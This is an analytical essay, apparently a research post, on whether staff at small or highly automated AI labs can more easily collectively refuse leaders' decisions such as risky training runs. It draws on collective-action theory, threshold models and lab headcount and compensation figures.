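# Does a small AI lab staff have more or less power to refuse its leaders?

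## Staff dissent at AI labs and why headcount matters

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. A lab's leaders decide which models to train, how to test them and when to release them, but they need employees to carry out those decisions. Employees who object can therefore sometimes force a change by refusing, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 when they threatened to quit unless the board brought back the chief executive it had just dismissed.

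Whether such a refusal works may depend a good deal on the size of the staff. AI systems already write most of the code at Anthropic, and if they take over enough of the remaining work, a lab that now employs thousands of people could run with dozens. The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups act together more easily than large ones, which suggests that a staff of forty could refuse more easily than a staff of four thousand. But leaders can also tell more easily who is behind a refusal in a small staff, and can pressure or replace them.

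### What employees can do

Suppose a lab's leaders have scheduled a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. Many of the staff think this run is too risky and want the leaders to stop it.

The mildest course is to object internally, by telling a manager, circulating a memo or writing to the board. One person can do this alone. It works best when the leaders lacked some piece of information, and it does little when they have already heard the argument and disagree. Some labs add a formal channel. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, employees other than the co-founders will receive a special class of shares that vote only on limited matters. The seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,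 takes the arrangement to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside trustees who elect a majority of the board. Staff may therefore have some say in a conflict between founders and trustees, but that is much less power than a vote on a training run would give them.

A staff letter of dissent needs many signatures, because leaders will look at how many people signed and how senior they are. If the signatures are public, leaders also learn who signed.

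One engineer can decline a task alone, but this usually has little effect. If she refuses to launch a run and a colleague agrees to do it, the run is only slightly delayed. To stop it, everyone able to launch it has to refuse, unless she alone knows something about the system that the task requires.

A strike, in which employees stop work together while keeping their claim to their jobs, requires a group almost by definition. So does a threat to leave together. One person can resign alone, and at a frontier lab will often find another job quickly. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes leading researchers moving repeatedly among the same few companies, with Google losing Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in a single month. This demand for their skills makes a joint threat to leave more believable, but it also lets each person leave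 quietly, which may not affect the training run. From here on, collective refusal means several employees together declining to do something, or threatening to leave, to change their leaders' decision.

The last option is to disclose the plan to outsiders, such as a journalist, a regulator or an independent safety organisation. One person can do this alone, and involving others may even be a drawback, since any of them could reveal that a disclosure is coming. The disclosure's effect depends on how the outsiders respond.

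Headcount affects disclosure differently from the other options. A smaller staff contains fewer potential whistleblowers, however well its members get on with one another. If every employee knows about a risk and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of employees. That is about 98% for 4,000 employees and about 4% for 40. These assumptions are crude, because most people in a large company will not know about any given risk, and people who know more may be more likely to speak. Still, the direction of the effect seems right.

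### Why people who agree may still not act

Stopping the run is a collective good, meaning that it benefits everyone on the staff who feared the run, whether or not they helped stop it. An engineer who wants the run stopped may reason that her colleagues will refuse anyway, so she can benefit without taking the risk herself. If enough people free ride in this way, the run goes ahead even though most of the staff oppose it.

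The participation threshold is the number or share of staff who must refuse for the refusal to succeed. Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees and its leaders would give way if 400 of them refused. An engineer there is pivotal, meaning that her refusal changes the outcome, only when exactly 399 others refuse. If 250 or 600 others refuse, her choice makes no difference. In a lab of 40 with the same 10% threshold, or four people, she is pivotal when exactly three others refuse.

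The share of staff who must refuse in order to stop a run may differ between a small lab and a large one. If the run depends on ten people who know how to operate the computing cluster, the threshold may be ten people in both labs.

The engineer has to weigh whatever good her refusal might do against the risk of retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or access, or other harm that an employer does to an employee because of dissent. The sums at stake are unusually large. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British company spent £258 million on an average of 110 employees that year, mostly in salaries and share awards. *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (IBTimes UK) reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options had a paper value of about $98.2 billion on 30 June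 2026, of which holders could already exercise about $50.1 billion. The other $48 billion or so still depended on conditions, and the usual condition for such awards is that the employee stays. Divided evenly among the 5,300 people Anthropic employed three months later, that $48 billion would be about $9 million each. The filing does not disclose the actual division, which is surely very uneven, but many employees plainly have a great deal to lose if they are dismissed.

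Exposure is the risk that leaders identify a dissenter and retaliate. An outsider can rarely be sure that a particular dismissal was retaliation. Mowshowitz recounts that when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the company cited mishandling of sensitive information, while the researchers said they believed the real reason was their safety advocacy. Even the suspicion of retaliation may deter colleagues from speaking up.

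### How many people work at the labs

The largest labs employ far more than forty people. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK, which cites the registration statement. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), who relied on a *Financial Times* report with two unnamed sources. The only figure for the industry as a whole is a guess by Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. She estimated that the 1,386 signers of a 2026 petition on the pace of AI development made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

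Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a small lab. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024, and by August 2026 it had hired just over 50 people and raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It is one of a group of new research companies that the press calls neolabs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 such companies founded over two years, with $23 billion raised among them. Another is Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Singh gives its funding ($2 billion, at a valuation of $12 billion) but not its headcount.

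Total headcount is a rough guide to the number of people who matter in a dispute over a training run. Anthropic's headcount of 5,300 includes sales and operations staff, few of whom could halt a run by refusing to work, though they could sign a letter or join a walkout. Even in a company of thousands, a run might depend directly on the work of a small group.

### Why research may need fewer people

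Most of the detailed evidence that AI is taking over lab work comes from Anthropic and is about Anthropic itself. In June 2026 the company said that Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code (code accepted into its software) and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to a summary by SmarterX. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports higher figures from the autumn filing, with Claude writing more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September and the average engineer contributing more than 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024.

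A simple calculation shows why figures like these make people think of very small labs. Anthropic ended 2024 with about 940 employees. Even if all of them had been engineers, about 21 engineers (940 divided by 45) working at the 2026 rate could produce as much code in a day as the whole company did then.

These figures do not establish that 21 people could have run the company. They are Anthropic's own, and the company warns that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic also does not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the generated code goes into use without human changes. Because it sells Claude as a programming tool, the figures also serve as advertising.

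The jump from eight times to more than 45 times within a single quarter is especially hard to interpret. Part of it probably reflects a real increase in volume, since Business Standard also reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude rose more than 250 times between January and September. Part may come from a change in what the company counts. Code volume is a poor measure of research anyway, because a lab must also choose which experiments to run and judge what the results mean. Anthropic says it increasingly uses Claude to run experiments, process training data and automate safety audits, but the filing's percentage covers only code.

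Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold over the period in which code per engineer rose 45-fold. Hiring can grow alongside productivity because an additional employee is worth more to the company when each one gets more done, and because people have to direct and review what the AI systems produce. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so by that measure the company needs far fewer people for each dollar of revenue, even though it employs more people overall.

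This could reverse if AI systems became good enough at directing and reviewing too. Human staff would then add cost and delay to work that didn't need them, and a lab that kept them all might fall behind one that did not. Anthropic is openly aiming at something similar, a process it calls "closing the loop", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Mowshowitz regards this as the company's core business plan. In a sign of the financial incentive, the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use, at the prices it charges customers, overtook its monthly spending on personnel in April 2026. That comparison leaves out stock-based pay, a large omission given the sums above, and customer prices may well exceed what the use costs Anthropic.

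As of late October 2026, no large frontier lab operates with only dozens of staff. The prospect of one doing so is extrapolated from self-reported figures, and I would not predict when it might happen.

### Small because young, small because automated

Today's labs with a few dozen staff are, in one important respect, a misleading guide to whether a small staff has more or less power to refuse its leaders. Safe Superintelligence, for example, is small because it is young and has chosen to hire few people. Its fifty or so staff do most of the research themselves, presumably with AI tools, and if ten of them left together, the company would lose a large part of its expertise.

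An automated lab could have the same headcount of fifty because AI systems do work that once took thousands of people. If ten of its staff left, the AI systems might carry on without much interruption. Two labs of the same size could therefore differ greatly in replaceability, meaning how little an employer loses when a given employee stops working. Axios reports that some researchers worry their bargaining power will shrink as AI automates more of the work.

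The two labs would also have reached fifty staff in different ways. The founders of a young lab must persuade people to join when they could work elsewhere. Leaders who cut a staff from 4,000 to 50 choose who stays, and could keep those least likely to object.

A young lab can show how quickly people in a small group learn each other's views, how visible each of them is to the leadership, and how easily key staff leave. Axios counts four co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab who left within a year, and notes that Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. As far as the reporting shows, these people were changing jobs and not trying to overturn a decision, so their departures are evidence of outside options and only indirectly of power to refuse.

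Setting aside how easily staff can be replaced, a fall in headcount from thousands to dozens should both strengthen and weaken their power to refuse. An engineer who wants a training run stopped can sound out her colleagues in an afternoon, and her own refusal is more likely to decide the outcome. But her leaders can identify her just as quickly. The open question is whether a smaller headcount does more to ease coordination or to expose each dissenter.

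## The case that a small staff organises more easily

Most of the case for small groups goes back to Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people in a small group may act together to further a common interest, but that people in a large group usually will not, even if all of them are rational and agree completely about what they want. He was disputing a common assumption among political scientists and sociologists that people who share an interest will act together to further it.

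### When one person has reason enough to act

Olson begins with one member deciding whether to obtain a collective good for the whole group at her own expense. Let V be the total value of the good to the group, F the fraction of that value she receives, and C the full cost of obtaining it. Acting alone is worth it to her when her gain, F × V, exceeds C, which Olson writes as F > C/V. In a group of n equal members, F is 1/n. Olson (2008) notes in *collective action*, a short entry for an economics dictionary, that each of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit and each of a million gets a millionth. The condition therefore gets harder to meet as the group grows.

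Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. Somebody will then probably provide it, and the group doesn't need to organise. In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains enough to act alone, but members notice whether a given colleague is doing her part. If one of six engineers drops out of a joint refusal, the other five carry more of the risk and may drop out too. Foreseeing this might keep her in, but Olson considered the outcome indeterminate. A "latent" group is so large that one member's contribution makes no perceptible difference to anyone else. Nobody reacts if she contributes nothing, so she has no reason to contribute.

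A latent group can still act if it has selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that each person receives depending on whether they took part. Olson's main example is the trade union. A closed shop, where only union members may work, penalises those who don't join. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in Britain in 1851, rewarded its members with sickness, unemployment and retirement benefits. Dissenting employees at a lab would struggle to offer anything comparable. The leaders control pay, promotion and share awards, so most of the selective incentives there encourage employees to comply.

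Social pressure is also a selective incentive, and it gives a small staff an advantage. Employees can shun a colleague who leaves the refusing to others, but Olson thought this works mainly where everyone meets face to face, and most people on a staff of 4,000 will never meet one another. Social pressure can also discourage refusal. If 35 of 40 employees support the training run, the other five will be under pressure to go along with it. Olson assumed perfect agreement within the group to show that large groups fail to act together even then, so his argument applies to a small staff only if its members already share an objection.

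He gives no headcount at which a group stops being small. That depends on whether members can notice each other's contributions, and so partly on what information they have. A published list of signatories, for instance, might make a large staff behave a little more like an intermediate group.

Much of the evidence in Olson's book concerns groups of well under forty people. Olson cites a study of a bank by John James, in which subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. He also cites an experiment in which groups of five boys generally outperformed groups of twelve. These findings only weakly support a claim about refusing an employer, because companies often make a committee small so that it will act, and none of these groups faced an opponent.

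Olson's account of the first unions is more relevant. In the United States, they appeared in the building trades, printing and shoemaking, where workplaces were small, while the steel and car factories were among the last to organise. The usual explanation is that small workshops employed more skilled workers. Olson replies that coal mining relied on unskilled labour, yet its small firms organised long before the large industrial firms. This is evidence that skill isn't the whole explanation, though coal mines differ from steelworks in many ways besides size.

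### A benefit that the staff divide

Suppose a lab's leaders have withdrawn share awards worth $40 million in total, divided equally among the staff. Any employee could get the awards restored for everyone by bringing a legal claim, which would cost her $500,000.

Suppose a claim costs $500,000 to bring and would gain the staff $40 million in total, shared equally. With 40 employees, each stands to gain $1 million and would be willing to bring the claim alone, but with 4,000, each stands to gain only $10,000 and nobody would. In Olson's terms, the ratio of cost to total benefit (C/V) is 1.25%, while each person's share of the benefit is 2.5% in the small staff and 0.025% in the large one. With 80 employees, each person's gain would equal the cost.

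This result depends on employees sharing the benefit equally. An employee who stood to receive more than 1.25% of the total benefit would bring the claim whatever the headcount. In a staff of 4,000, that is fifty times the average share, which is quite possible if early employees hold far more stock than recent ones. Olson observed that in such cases the member with the most at stake tends to bear the cost for everybody, and he called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

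Even a privileged group can fail to act, because each member may wait for another to go first. Olson mentions this possibility but doubts that the mistake would last. The problem may be more serious than he suggests. Suppose the 40 employees cannot talk to each other. An employee who brings the claim is sure of a net gain of $500,000, while one who waits gets $1 million if any of the other 39 brings it, and nothing otherwise. The two options are equally good when there is a 50% chance that none of the other 39 will act. If all 40 are equally likely to act, each does so with a probability of about 1.8%, and there is a 49% chance that nobody brings the claim. A single meeting could prevent this, because the staff could agree on who will bring the claim and split the cost, at $12,500 each.

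Olson also expected small groups to obtain too little of a good that comes in degrees, such as extra weeks of safety testing before a release. An employee who makes personal sacrifices to push for more weeks will stop when her share of the benefit from another week no longer outweighs the sacrifice it would take. If she is one of 40 employees who benefit equally, the group would still gain 40 times as much from that week as she would sacrifice.

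### A benefit that does not shrink with headcount

Unlike a recovered $40 million, the benefit of preventing a catastrophe isn't divided among the staff. An engineer who fears that a training run will lead to disaster gains the same from stopping it whether she has 40 colleagues or 4,000, but with 4,000 her own choice is less likely to decide whether it stops.

Suppose a refusal succeeds only if a majority of the staff join, and each of an employee's colleagues has an independent 50% chance of joining. With 40 colleagues, she is pivotal if exactly 20 of them join, and the chance of that is about 0.125. With 4,000 colleagues, exactly 2,000 must join, and the chance is about 0.0126. For n colleagues the chance is close to √(2/(πn)), so a staff a hundred times larger makes her about ten times less likely to be pivotal. In the divisible case, the same increase made her gain a hundred times smaller.

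If joining costs her $500,000, she has reason to join when the chance that her joining makes the difference, multiplied by the value she places on stopping the run, exceeds that sum. Stopping the run must be worth more than about $4 million to her in the small staff and about $40 million in the large one. Someone who would give up $10 million to prevent the run should therefore join in the small staff but not in the large one.

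The 50% assumption favours the large staff. If each colleague is only 40% likely to join, the chance of being pivotal falls to about 5.5% with 40 colleagues and to practically zero with 4,000. More realistically, an engineer does not know how willing her colleagues are. If she considers every probability of joining from 0% to 100% equally likely, her chance of being pivotal is 1/(n + 1), which is about 2.4% with 40 colleagues and 0.025% with 4,000. Her chance is then again nearly a hundred times higher on the small staff.

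Olson believed that even an unselfish person would not contribute in a large group, because her contribution would have no perceptible effect. He compared it to holding back a flood with a pail. The comparison does not fit a refusal that succeeds only if enough people join, because one more participant usually makes no difference but occasionally decides the outcome. An engineer who thinks a run might kill a great many people could reasonably make a large personal sacrifice for a 1% chance of stopping it. So for employees who mainly worry about harm to outsiders, a large staff may be less of an obstacle than Olson's argument implies.

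People may also not reason this way. Oliver (2004), summarising research on social movements in the university lecture notes *Collective action theory*, reports that participants often reject the free-rider argument outright and credit themselves with the influence the group would have if everyone acted as they did. If lab employees think like that, the low chance of being pivotal in a large staff will deter fewer of them than the arithmetic implies.

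### Finding out what colleagues think

The calculations so far assume that each employee guesses what the others will do. In practice she can ask them, and this may be the largest advantage of a small staff. Suppose that 20 of her 40 colleagues have told her they will join if she does, and the rest have declined. If she believes them, her estimated chance of being pivotal rises from 12.5% to 100%.

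Olson credits the philosopher David Hume with an early version of this point. Hume imagined two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own together. They can do it because it is easy for them "to know each other's mind" and each sees that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought that a thousand people could hardly agree on such a plan, and that each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

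The number of pairs in a staff grows much faster than headcount. Forty people form 780 pairs, and 4,000 people form about 8 million. A message to a company-wide channel still reaches everyone at once, and Olson himself thought that a larger group needs more resources to organise in total but not necessarily more per member. The number of pairs is a better guide to how well people know each other than to how hard they are to reach. In a staff of 4,000, an engineer has to rely on people she has never met, and she cannot easily tell which of them mean what they say.

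An employee at a large lab could in principle ask a random sample of 100 colleagues and estimate the share of staff who oppose a run to within about ten percentage points. But the people she can safely ask are her friends and her own team, who probably share her views more than the average employee does. Even with a good sample, she would learn how many people object but not how many would refuse.

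Large companies consist of small teams, and Olson allowed for this. He used the term "federal" group for a large group made up of small ones, each with enough personal contact for social pressure to work. A lab of 4,000 people might contain a hundred teams of 40, and if a trusted person in each team spoke for it, those hundred people could coordinate the whole staff. Someone would have to build this network, and Olson thought the small groups would need a reason to join it, such as a service from the central body. Staff who had built the network before a dispute began would avoid much of the disadvantage of size.

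A small staff is also likely to organise faster. In the dictionary entry, Olson expected small groups to succeed if they have time to bargain, and large groups to succeed only occasionally and usually after a long while. Unions could take decades to organise an industry. If employees hear that a training run will start in three weeks, organising before then is plausible for forty people who already know each other but much harder for 4,000 who do not.

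### When a larger staff does better

Some of the many criticisms of Olson's claim about size apply directly to AI labs. Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), argued that he was right only about goods whose cost rises with the number of people who share them. Their example is a university department whose members must share all computer terminals, which cost $500 each. In a department of ten, a terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access, so she will buy one only if full access is worth more than $5,000 to her. In a department of 100, it would have to be worth more than $50,000.

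Many goods cost the same however many people benefit, a property economists call jointness of supply. Lobbying for a law, for example, costs no more if a million people gain from it than if a thousand do. A larger group has an advantage with such goods because it is more likely to contain someone able and willing to pay. Oliver and Marwell suppose that one computer user in a hundred would pay to connect the whole installation to an international network. The chance that an installation has at least one such person is about 10% with 10 users, about 60% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. The formula for n users is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the same kind of calculation that showed a whistleblower is more likely in a large lab.

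Whether this applies to a refusal depends on how the number of employees needed to make it work changes with headcount. Suppose that a fixed proportion of employees are willing to refuse regardless of what others do, and that four employees can stop a run in a lab of 40. In a lab of 4,000, it might also take four if the run depends on a few specialists, or 400 if the leaders respond only when a tenth of the staff refuse. The table shows the chance that enough employees are willing.

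| Share of staff willing to refuse | 40 staff, 4 needed | 4,000 staff, 4 needed | 4,000 staff, 400 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| 15% | 87% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If four people are enough in either lab, the large staff is more likely to have them, as Oliver and Marwell would predict. If a tenth of the staff must refuse, the result depends on how common willingness is, and a larger headcount in this model mainly reduces the role of chance. When willing employees are rare, a small staff may still contain enough of them by luck, but a large staff has almost no chance of doing so. When they are fairly common, the large staff is almost certain to have enough, while the small one may fall short by bad luck.

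The middle column counts willing employees anywhere in the company. If only 40 of the 4,000 have jobs that the run depends on, the first column applies instead.

Oliver and Marwell add the more surprising result that a larger group may need fewer contributors. They imagine users chipping in for a $125 software package, with an average willingness to pay of $5. If everyone would pay exactly $5, it takes 25 people. If willingness varies around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1, the most generous 20 people are enough in a group of 100, and the most generous 16 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more unusually generous people. This applies less well to refusal than to money, because one generous person can pay another's share, but a very committed engineer can refuse only once. She might still draft the letter, approach hesitant colleagues and pay for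 a lawyer, and a large staff is more likely to include someone like her.

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argued in early 2025 that "a small number of committed employees" can influence how a lab develops its models. He reasons that building anything new takes many people, and that very few people know how to build the best models (perhaps 100 in the world, one technologist told him). He concedes that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone. His evidence consists of past episodes of staff pressure and private conversations with people at the labs, so it is suggestive at best. Even if he is right, his claim does not favour small labs, because a few committed people are easier to find among 4,000 employees than among 40. His first reason would also no longer hold in an automated lab, where building something new would not take many people.

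Esteban and Ray made a different criticism of Olson in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001). They modelled several groups competing for a prize, with each member choosing how much effort to give. They agree that people give less in a larger group, but the group's total effort still rises if each additional hour is sufficiently more burdensome to a member than the one before. When the burden rises more steeply than a quadratic function of effort, larger groups are more likely to win even if the members have to divide the prize among themselves.

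A simplified version without rival groups shows why. Suppose the burden of giving one more hour rises with the square of the hours already given, and a staff grows from 40 to 4,000 while the total prize stays the same. Each person now gains a hundredth as much from contributing, so she stops at a hundredth of the burden she would have accepted in the smaller staff. She reaches that point after a tenth of the hours. Since there are a hundred times as many people, their total effort is ten times greater.

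Esteban and Ray's model describes some kinds of dissent well. Thousands of employees could each spend an hour reading a memo and adding a comment, and the leaders might find that hard to ignore. But the model assumes that people give up almost nothing by making a small first effort. An engineer either refuses to work on a run or does not, and she may lose her job the first time she refuses. The result therefore strengthens the case for large staffs more for petitions and internal campaigns than for refusals.

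### Experiments with groups of up to 100

Olson's claim that large groups fail is partly a prediction about behaviour, and experimenters have tested it with money. In a typical public-good experiment, each participant receives a sum and decides how much to put into a common fund. Each dollar in the fund pays every member of the group a fixed amount, called the marginal per capita return. If that return is 4 cents in a group of 100, a participant who contributes a dollar gets back 4 cents, while the group gets $4 in total. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each participant earns more by keeping her own money.

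*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports a series of such experiments with groups of up to 100 people. The large groups provided the good in the same way as small groups in which each person's contribution mattered much more, even though Olson's reasoning suggests that contributions should have collapsed when each one had almost no effect. Contributions in the large groups did respond strongly to small changes in the marginal per capita return. The researchers suggest that people cooperate when the advantages of mutual cooperation stand out to them, and a second series of experiments supported this explanation.

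These results count against the strongest version of Olson's claim, that members of a latent group have no reason to contribute and so will not. They give little reason to think that size is an advantage, since the large groups only matched the small ones. If cooperation depends on salience, a large lab staff might cooperate readily against a danger that everyone can see, but poorly against one that its leaders plausibly deny. It is less clear how far the finding applies to a real dispute, because groups of 100 are still far smaller than a staff of 4,000, and a participant who contributes to a common fund risks only her payment for the session.

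### The cost that Olson's formula leaves out

Olson's basic model does not include punishment for taking part. The costs he counts are the resources needed to obtain the good and the effort of communicating, bargaining and running an organisation. He knew that employers fought unions, sometimes with hired gangs, but in his formula the cost, C, is the same whoever bears it and however many colleagues she has. An employee who defies her leaders also has to count possible retaliation, which could well be more likely when she is one of forty. In the $40 million example, the small staff would stop being a privileged group once the expected cost to each participant passed $1 million.

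## The case that a small staff is easier to punish

In the example of the $40 million claim, an employee on the staff of 40 would net $500,000 by acting alone. If dismissal would cost her $9 million in share awards, a 5.6% chance of dismissal would cancel that gain. Even a modest risk of retaliation can therefore cancel the advantage Olson saw in small groups, and there are several reasons to expect a higher risk in a small staff.

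### Working out who it was

Leaders need fewer clues to identify a leaker in a small staff. Suppose an employee tells a journalist that the leaders plan to skip a safety test, and the leaders know that the source had access to a certain document, was in the office on Tuesday and uses British spelling. If each clue rules out half of the remaining suspects, these three clues leave 500 suspects in a staff of 4,000 and five in a staff of 40. The leaders would need about 12 such clues to identify one person in the larger staff and five or six in the smaller one.

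The leaders may not need to identify the source. If they dismiss one suspect at random, the source has a one in 500 chance of losing her job at the large lab and a one in five chance at the small one. The other four suspects at the small lab run the same risk, so they have a reason to help find her.

Even if an employee reports anonymously, the contents of her report may identify her. If only three people attended the meeting where the leaders decided to skip a test, anyone who reads an accurate account of it can infer that one of the three was the source. Her risk of being identified therefore depends more on how many people knew what she reported than on headcount, although headcount limits how many could have known. A large lab might restrict a sensitive project to a dozen people, while everyone at a lab of 40 might hear about a similar project over lunch. The small lab would then have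 more suspects.

Small and medium-sized organisations find it difficult to keep whistleblowing confidential, according to *Organisation size*, a short guide by Khoshabi (2017) for the anti-corruption group Transparency International. *Whistling While They Work*, a guide for Australian public agencies by Roberts, Brown and Olsen (2011), recommends that employers plan how to support staff in workplaces where confidentiality is impossible.

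An engineer who openly refuses to launch a training run has already identified herself. The risk of being identified matters more earlier, when she is sounding out her colleagues. Suppose each colleague she approaches has a 2% chance of telling the leaders. To reach a majority of a 40-person staff she must recruit 20 others, and even if all of them agree, there is a 33% chance that at least one informs on her. At the same odds, a campaign to recruit 2,000 people would almost certainly leak, but an informer in that campaign might know only the person who approached him, who could be one of a hundred recruiters.

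### Sharing the risk of dismissal

If leaders respond to a refusal by dismissing three participants at random, each participant has a 0.15% chance of losing her job in a group of 2,000 and a 15% chance in a group of 20. For someone with $9 million at stake, the expected loss is $13,500 in the large group and $1.35 million in the small one.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about riots and strikes in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He noted that a rioter's chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He expected workers to watch how many colleagues had committed themselves before joining a strike, because being one of only a few strikers is risky. He also expected untenured teachers to hold back longer than tenured ones.

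The hundredfold difference holds only if leaders would dismiss three people whatever the headcount, but a company of 4,000 can spare more people than a company of 40. Suppose each could do without 5% of its staff, and leaders would dismiss that many: 200 people at the large lab and two at the small one. If half the staff took part, each participant would face a 10% risk at either lab. A larger staff reduces the risk only if something else limits the number of dismissals, such as lawsuits or bad publicity. Both probably do to some extent, since 200 dismissals over a safety dispute would attract far more attention than two. The large staff therefore probably still has an advantage, but one much smaller than a hundredfold.

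Leaders would also probably punish the organisers rather than pick people at random, and the organisers may face a high risk however large the staff is. Having many participants then mostly protects the people who join later.

Leaders can also dismiss dissenters one at a time and hope the others stay out of it. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) models an attacker facing two potential victims. If the second victim knows she is next, she helps the first resist, because otherwise she will face the attacker alone. Attacking the two in turn therefore works only if the second is unsure whether she is a target.

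An example with invented numbers shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose dismissal would cost an engineer $9 million, helping a threatened colleague would cost her $1 million, and resisting together would halve her chance of dismissal if the leaders target her next. If she is certain to be next, helping reduces her expected loss from $9 million to $5.5 million. If she is unsure, helping is worthwhile only if she thinks her chance of being next is above about 22%. In a staff of 4,000, most people could reasonably think their chance is much lower. In a staff of 40, those who share the dismissed colleague's views probably know who they are, so this tactic may work less well against them.

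### Paying people to stay out

Leaders can also pay employees not to join a refusal. If a refusal needs 21 of 40 employees, the leaders can defeat it by paying 20 of them. If it needs 2,001 of 4,000, they must pay 2,000. At $5 million each, that is $100 million for the small staff and $10 billion for the large one. $100 million is less than 2% of what Safe Superintelligence has raised.

The number of offers leaders must make depends on how many employees a refusal needs to succeed. If any four people could stop a run at the lab of 40, the leaders would have to win over 37 of them, at a cost of $185 million. They can also ignore employees who would never have joined the refusal. If only 25 of the 40 are willing to refuse and the refusal needs 21, five offers are enough.

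Whether leaders can afford these sums depends on how much the run is worth to them per employee. A lab that uses automation to shrink from 4,000 staff to 40 might be worth as much as before, and could then pay each person a hundred times as much.

Each person's agreement may also cost far less than $5 million. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) analyses how an outsider can stop a group from cooperating, using two games, one of which is the stag hunt. In this game, hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will help does better to catch a hare alone. A joint refusal is similar for employees who would join if enough others did but would otherwise rather keep their jobs. The leaders can then prevent the refusal by making each employee doubt that the others will join, without changing anyone's mind about the training run.

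Economists have studied this effect in exclusive contracts. Suppose a seller wants to keep out a competitor that will enter the market only if enough buyers are free to switch. All the buyers would benefit from the competition. But a buyer who expects the others to sign exclusive contracts also expects the competitor to stay away, so she loses nothing by signing too. In 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston built on earlier work by Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley to show that a seller can exploit this cheaply by making different offers to different buyers or approaching them in turn.

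The same reasoning applies to the staff of 40. Suppose the run is worth $150 million to the leaders, and they approach the employees one at a time. The first employee knows that if she declines, the leaders can still recruit the 20 they need from the other 39. Even if the first 20 all declined, the leaders could pay each of the last 20 the full $5 million and still profit. The refusal will fail whatever she does, so she might as well accept a small payment. The next employee can reason the same way, so the leaders may end up paying very little.

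This argument also applies to a large staff, since leaders with 4,000 employees have even more people to turn to when somebody declines. Spier and Che studied a related problem in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, where a defendant makes settlement offers to several plaintiffs with similar claims. The plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and the loss is worse when there are more plaintiffs or when the offers come one after another. If employees are as calculating as these models assume, the gap between $100 million and $10 billion could largely disappear. In practice, a small staff would still be easier to buy off, because leaders could hold 20 conversations in a few days, while 2,000 would take much longer and would probably reach the press.

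Leaders could also rank the staff and pay them very different amounts, even when two engineers have the same job and the same doubts. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) describes a scheme that offers each person enough to accept if she assumes that everyone ranked above her has accepted and everyone below her has not. The first person needs the most money because she expects the rest of the staff to still be refusing. Those lower down need less because they expect more of their colleagues to have already accepted. If the payments in the lab of 40 fell in equal steps from $5 million for the first person to $250,000 for the twentieth, the total would be $52.5 million, about half the original bill.

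These tactics rely on employees believing that others are accepting. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) found that the seller's strategy fails when buyers cannot see one another's offers, under two common assumptions about what a buyer infers from an unexpected offer. In a staff of 40, news that ten colleagues have accepted would spread without help from the leaders. At a large lab, the leaders could announce the offers to everyone, but then the press would hear about them too.

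Posner and colleagues also list sabotaging communication as a way to divide a group. A small staff has the advantage here, because forty people could still meet in somebody's living room if leaders closed an internal message channel, whereas most of a staff of 4,000 could be cut off from one another.

### Removing the person who would go first

The tactics described so far target people who are already considering whether to join a refusal. Leaders may also be able to prevent a refusal by removing one person. Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she will. He used the term "instigators" for people with a threshold of zero, who act even if nobody else does.

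His best-known example has 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins him, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 riot. Changing one person's threshold by one can reduce the riot from 100 people to one. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would still break a window, but nobody would join him, because everyone else would need to see at least two people rioting first.

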